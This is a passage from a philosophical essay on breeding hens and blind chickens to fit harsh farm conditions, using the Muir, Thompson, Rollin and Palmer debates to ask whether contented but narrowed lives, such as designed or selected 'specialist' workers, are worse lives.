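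Competition among workers could differ in the same way. Employers who copied the most productive individuals might fill the world with workers who succeed partly by getting in their colleagues' way, and many of these workers would be like the strivers, who can't all get what they want. Employers who copied whole teams would have less reason to copy such workers.

### Fit for a cage

Muir concluded that the selected hens were better adapted and had better well-being. He was surely right that hens are better off not being pecked to death. But he selected families for survival and egg laying, and hens can survive and lay eggs without liking where they live.

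Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, compared the behaviour of the same three kinds of hen after seven generations of selection, with mixed results. In shared cages, the selected hens had the fewest aggressive encounters and the commercial hens had the most. But the selected hens usually did not differ from the controls in tests of fear, or in how they fed and moved in a frustrating situation. Hens were more fearful in shared cages than in single ones. When the researchers matched birds in pairs, selected and control hens were equally aggressive, and selected males were more aggressive than control males. The breeding seems to have made the hens hurt each other less in a crowded cage without making them generally calmer or less afraid.

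Even calm behaviour can be misleading. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* cites a 1979 experiment by Duncan on two strains of bird, one flighty and one docile. After a disturbance, the flighty birds panicked, but their heart rates returned to normal sooner than those of the docile birds. The docile birds may have been too frightened to move.

The review raises a similar problem about dust-bathing, which hens in bare cages cannot do properly. Breeders could try to produce hens that never attempt it, but these hens might still be motivated to dust-bathe, since the breeding might have changed only what it takes to trigger the behaviour. A hen like this would resemble one of Bostrom's workers who keeps her old inclinations permanently suppressed, and her life would fall short by the preference standard. Dust-bathing also controls parasites, so even a hen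 that had lost all interest in it would still have parasites and one less way to control them. The review warns that farmers should not use hens' greater ability to cope as a reason to keep them in extreme conditions.

Muir's experiment shows that selection can fit animals to a harsh environment within a few generations, but not that the hens want to live in cages or live well there. A researcher could learn more about what the hens want by measuring how hard they would work for space, dust and nests. If the hens ignored all three, the first premise of the argument from satisfaction would hold for them. People would still disagree about whether such a hen had a good life.

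### Blind chickens

In 2008, the philosopher Paul Thompson described a harder case, which he called the blind chicken problem. Blind chickens may fare better than sighted ones in crowded industrial farms. Yet most people think it would be wrong to breed chickens to be blind for this reason, and Thompson found it difficult to say why. A utilitarian who wants less suffering should welcome breeding them. Someone who believes that animals have rights may not object to livestock that feel nothing, because such creatures would have no rights to violate.

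Bernard Rollin, a philosopher who wrote about farm animals, thought that engineers may change an animal's *telos* (its nature, including the activities that matter to it) if its welfare does not suffer. Rollin (1996), in *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture*, called this condition the "conservation of welfare". Shriver (2020), in *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock*, quotes his 1995 version, which requires that engineered animals be "no worse off, in terms of suffering" than the stock they came from.

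Specialists whose work caused them no pain would easily meet Rollin's condition, and so would a line of bookkeepers who felt nothing. Rollin wanted a rule about suffering to stop engineers from making things worse in that one respect, and it can do so, but a numb flock would satisfy it as well as a flourishing one. Milligan (2022), in *Animal Telos and Preference Adaptation*, agrees that a pragmatic concern for welfare might lead to Rollin's position, but argues that his approach leaves out some important harms.

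The philosopher Clare Palmer replied to Thompson that, because of the non-identity problem, the loss of sight does not harm a chicken if the change takes place before the chicken exists. For the same reason it does not benefit the chicken, so people who defend the breeding as a kindness to the birds are mistaken too. Palmer admits that this gives a surprising importance to timing. If a farmer fed hens a chemical that blinded embryos already developing inside them, he would be harming or benefiting those particular chickens, although the flock might look exactly like one bred to be blind.

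Thompson tentatively suggested that the real objection might be to the people involved, whose project shows arrogance, coldness and calculating greed. This resembles Chomanski's charge against the designers of servants. Palmer was not convinced, because few people think selective breeding is vicious in itself, and someone could breed animals this way out of compassion, to try to reduce their suffering.

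*Beyond Welfare* (2004), a paper on Rollin's argument, bases the objection on the animal's dignity. It rejects the claims that removing a capacity always harms an animal's welfare or always violates its integrity. But it holds that respect for dignity gives us some reason not to prevent an animal from developing the functions normal for its species, even if the animal would fare better without them. If only agents can fail to show respect, this reason too disappears when selection, rather than an agent, removes the capacity. What is normal for a species would also change as blind chickens became common, the difficulty McMahan raised with his enhanced chimpanzees.

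More evidence about the animals would help only up to a point. Kramer and Meijboom (2021) note that we may be unable to say whether newer breeding technologies improve animals' welfare until people have tested the technologies and agreed on what animal welfare is. A farmer can count injuries in a flock of blind chickens, but the count won't show whether a chicken that feels no lack is still deprived of something good.

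### Designing and gaining

Some fish in dark caves have also evolved to be blind, because sight stopped being useful to their ancestors. Hardly anyone thinks that somebody has wronged these fish, or that their existence is an outrage. Part of our unease about the blind chicken must therefore come from the farmer's choice to alter the bird because that was cheaper than improving the shed.

A maker can design a creature, gain from it, or do both, and we can vary these separately. Imagine four groups of specialists with exactly the same working days:

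- A company designs them and sells their work.
- An eccentric designs them, puts them on a remote island, and never looks at their ledgers.
- Selection produces them, and a company uses their work without paying, since they have no use for money.
- Selection produces them, and they keep ledgers that nobody else will ever read.

Every objection in this section applies to the company that designs its workers. The eccentric gains nothing, so he is not exploiting anyone, but he has decided what other people will live for. The company that finds willing workers has not decided what they will live for, though it may be taking unfair advantage of people who will never ask for a share. In the last group, nobody has done anything objectionable. The specialists on the island live the same lives as the company's designed workers, so if the specialists seem less troubling, it can't be because their lives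 are better.

Some people will feel no unease about the last group, so they won't object to the preference standard here. Others will still think something is wrong, and comparing the specialists with the cave fish may help them. A fish in a dark cave seems to lose little by being blind. But if a human population living in the same caves gradually lost its capacity for affection, many of us would think its members had poorer lives, even though nobody had designed them or profited, and none of them minded. Anyone who thinks so must believe that affection is good for people who do not want it, or at least that lives with it are better than lives without it.

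A critic might hold people alive today responsible, as a maker would be. If they can foresee that competition will fill the future with specialists, and could prevent it, they are in something like the farmer's position when he chooses between a better shed and a blind bird. But few people would blame them for letting competition replace music lovers with equally contented lovers of painting. To blame them for the specialists, the critic must first show that a life with nothing in it but ledgers is worse than the life it would replace.
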